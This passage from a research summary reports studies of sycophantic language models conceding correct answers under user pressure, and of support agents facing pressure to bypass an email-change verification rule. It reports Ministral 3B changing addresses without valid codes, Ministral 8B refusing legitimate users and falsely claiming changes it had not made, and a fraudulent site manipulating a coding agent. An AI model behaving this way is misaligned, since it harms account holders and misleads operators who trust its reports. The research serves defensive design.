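| Ministral 3 3B | 21% | 74% | 90% | 74% | 86% |

Llama gave in to nearly everyone, so it would rank first if only corrections were counted. Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones, with a sensitivity of 1.5 to 1.8 under every kind of pressure. Sensitivity was below 0.9 for DeepSeek and the Ministral models, and Llama gave in too consistently for a meaningful estimate.

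Five of the seven models conceded more readily when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed, and four became worse at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. A citation raised the share of right answers that Ministral 14B gave up by 25 percentage points, but raised the share of wrong answers it corrected by only 3. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so the drop in discrimination is more striking because a model that knew the literature could have used the citation to tell the cases apart.

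Stronger wording had little effect. It made one model slightly more likely to concede and the GPT-6 models less likely. When a conversation included several challenges, models were nearly always most likely to give in to the first one.

Each model's right and wrong answers were to different questions, so the sensitivity figures depend on the questions. Basta and colleagues note that the two groups may have differed in difficulty. A model could have conceded more often on the questions it got wrong because it was less sure of its answers, without recognizing that the user's answer was correct.

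### Re-checking without conceding

A challenge can justify rechecking an answer without justifying a change to it. In the control condition, which asked models to double-check, most models rarely gave up a right answer, but they often did when told that another answer was correct. Llama gave up right answers 4% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so the user's claim, rather than the act of reconsidering, must account for nearly all of the difference.

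Double-checking alone was also a poor way to find errors. GPT-6 Luna changed only 3% of its wrong answers when asked to double-check, but adopted the right answer 46% of the time when a user disagreed and gave it. The 3% figure is low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a model repeatedly got wrong. An agent that keeps reaching the same wrong answer probably needs an outside source more than another attempt at reasoning.

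Basta and colleagues tried to teach models the distinction with an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. Models were to re-check their answer when a user insisted, claimed expertise or said that others agreed, but change it only for an argument or fact that held up when they reworked the problem. The table shows the results when the user claimed expertise.

| Model | Gave up a right answer, without instruction | Gave up a right answer, with instruction | Corrected a wrong answer, without instruction | Corrected a wrong answer, with instruction |
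|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% | 1% | 61% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 11% | 99% | 38% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62% | 78% | 88% | 87% |

GPT-6 Luna and Llama conceded less often, whether the challenger was right or wrong. Ministral 3B gave up more correct answers than before. Only Llama became reliably better at distinguishing correct challenges from incorrect ones, and only when the user cited a source. Part of that gain came from Llama having previously conceded almost every time.

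Whether such a change in bias helps depends on how often users are right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the figures for GPT-6 Luna imply that the instruction improves its answers only when fewer than about 17% of challenges are correct. For Llama, which conceded far too easily without the instruction, the threshold is about 59%.

The models had no search engine or textbook to consult, so they could re-check only by thinking again, without new evidence to separate good challenges from bad ones. This probably explains why the instruction mostly changed how readily they conceded. Basta and colleagues suggest testing whether tools for verifying users' claims would help models tell the two apart. The findings on false search results suggest that such tools would help only if their answers were independent of the challenger and usually right.

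### A condition that the user can't argue with

In a second study, the same seven models worked as customer-support agents. A user asked to change the email address on an account, which the agent's instructions allowed only if a system message reported that the user had entered a valid verification code. If the code was invalid or missing, the agent had to refuse and offer to send a new code or pass the case to a person. The user then applied pressure by claiming authority, citing a source, saying that others agreed, or repeating the demand.

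In 960 conversations each, five models never made the change without a valid code, and they made it in at least 98% of conversations where the code was valid. The five included Llama and DeepSeek, which had readily given up right answers.

This is probably because these agents had much less to judge. On a hard question about law or chemistry, a user's expertise might be a reason to think the user is right. On the account, the system message alone determined what the agent should do, and a user's expertise or friends' agreement could not make an invalid code valid. The instructions also described the system's report as authoritative. A model that is bad at weighing claims can still follow a rule that doesn't require weighing them.

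Even so, the condition was only text in a prompt, and a model could break it. Ministral 3B changed the address without a valid code in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user had claimed authority. Ministral 8B rarely did this, but it refused half of the users who had a valid code and told another 20% that it had made the change when it had not. An operator who relied on its messages instead of the record of its tool calls would have missed these false claims.

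A designer can enforce the condition in the tool, so that the program can't change an address without a valid code, whatever the model outputs. A separate gate between an agent's plans and its actions works the same way. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) describes a fraudulent site that gives a coding agent genuine help, then shows it a notice that the agent can't verify. In that case, an authorization rule blocks the harmful step that the agent's judgement fails to stop.

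The study used only one type of request, and its verification system never made a mistake. A thief with a stolen code would satisfy the rule. This kind of rule also needs something definite to test. For deliveries, a designer could require confirmation through a phone number already on file before the agent sends anything expensive to a new address. A question such as whether a treatment works usually has no code to enter, so the agent still has to judge the evidence it finds.
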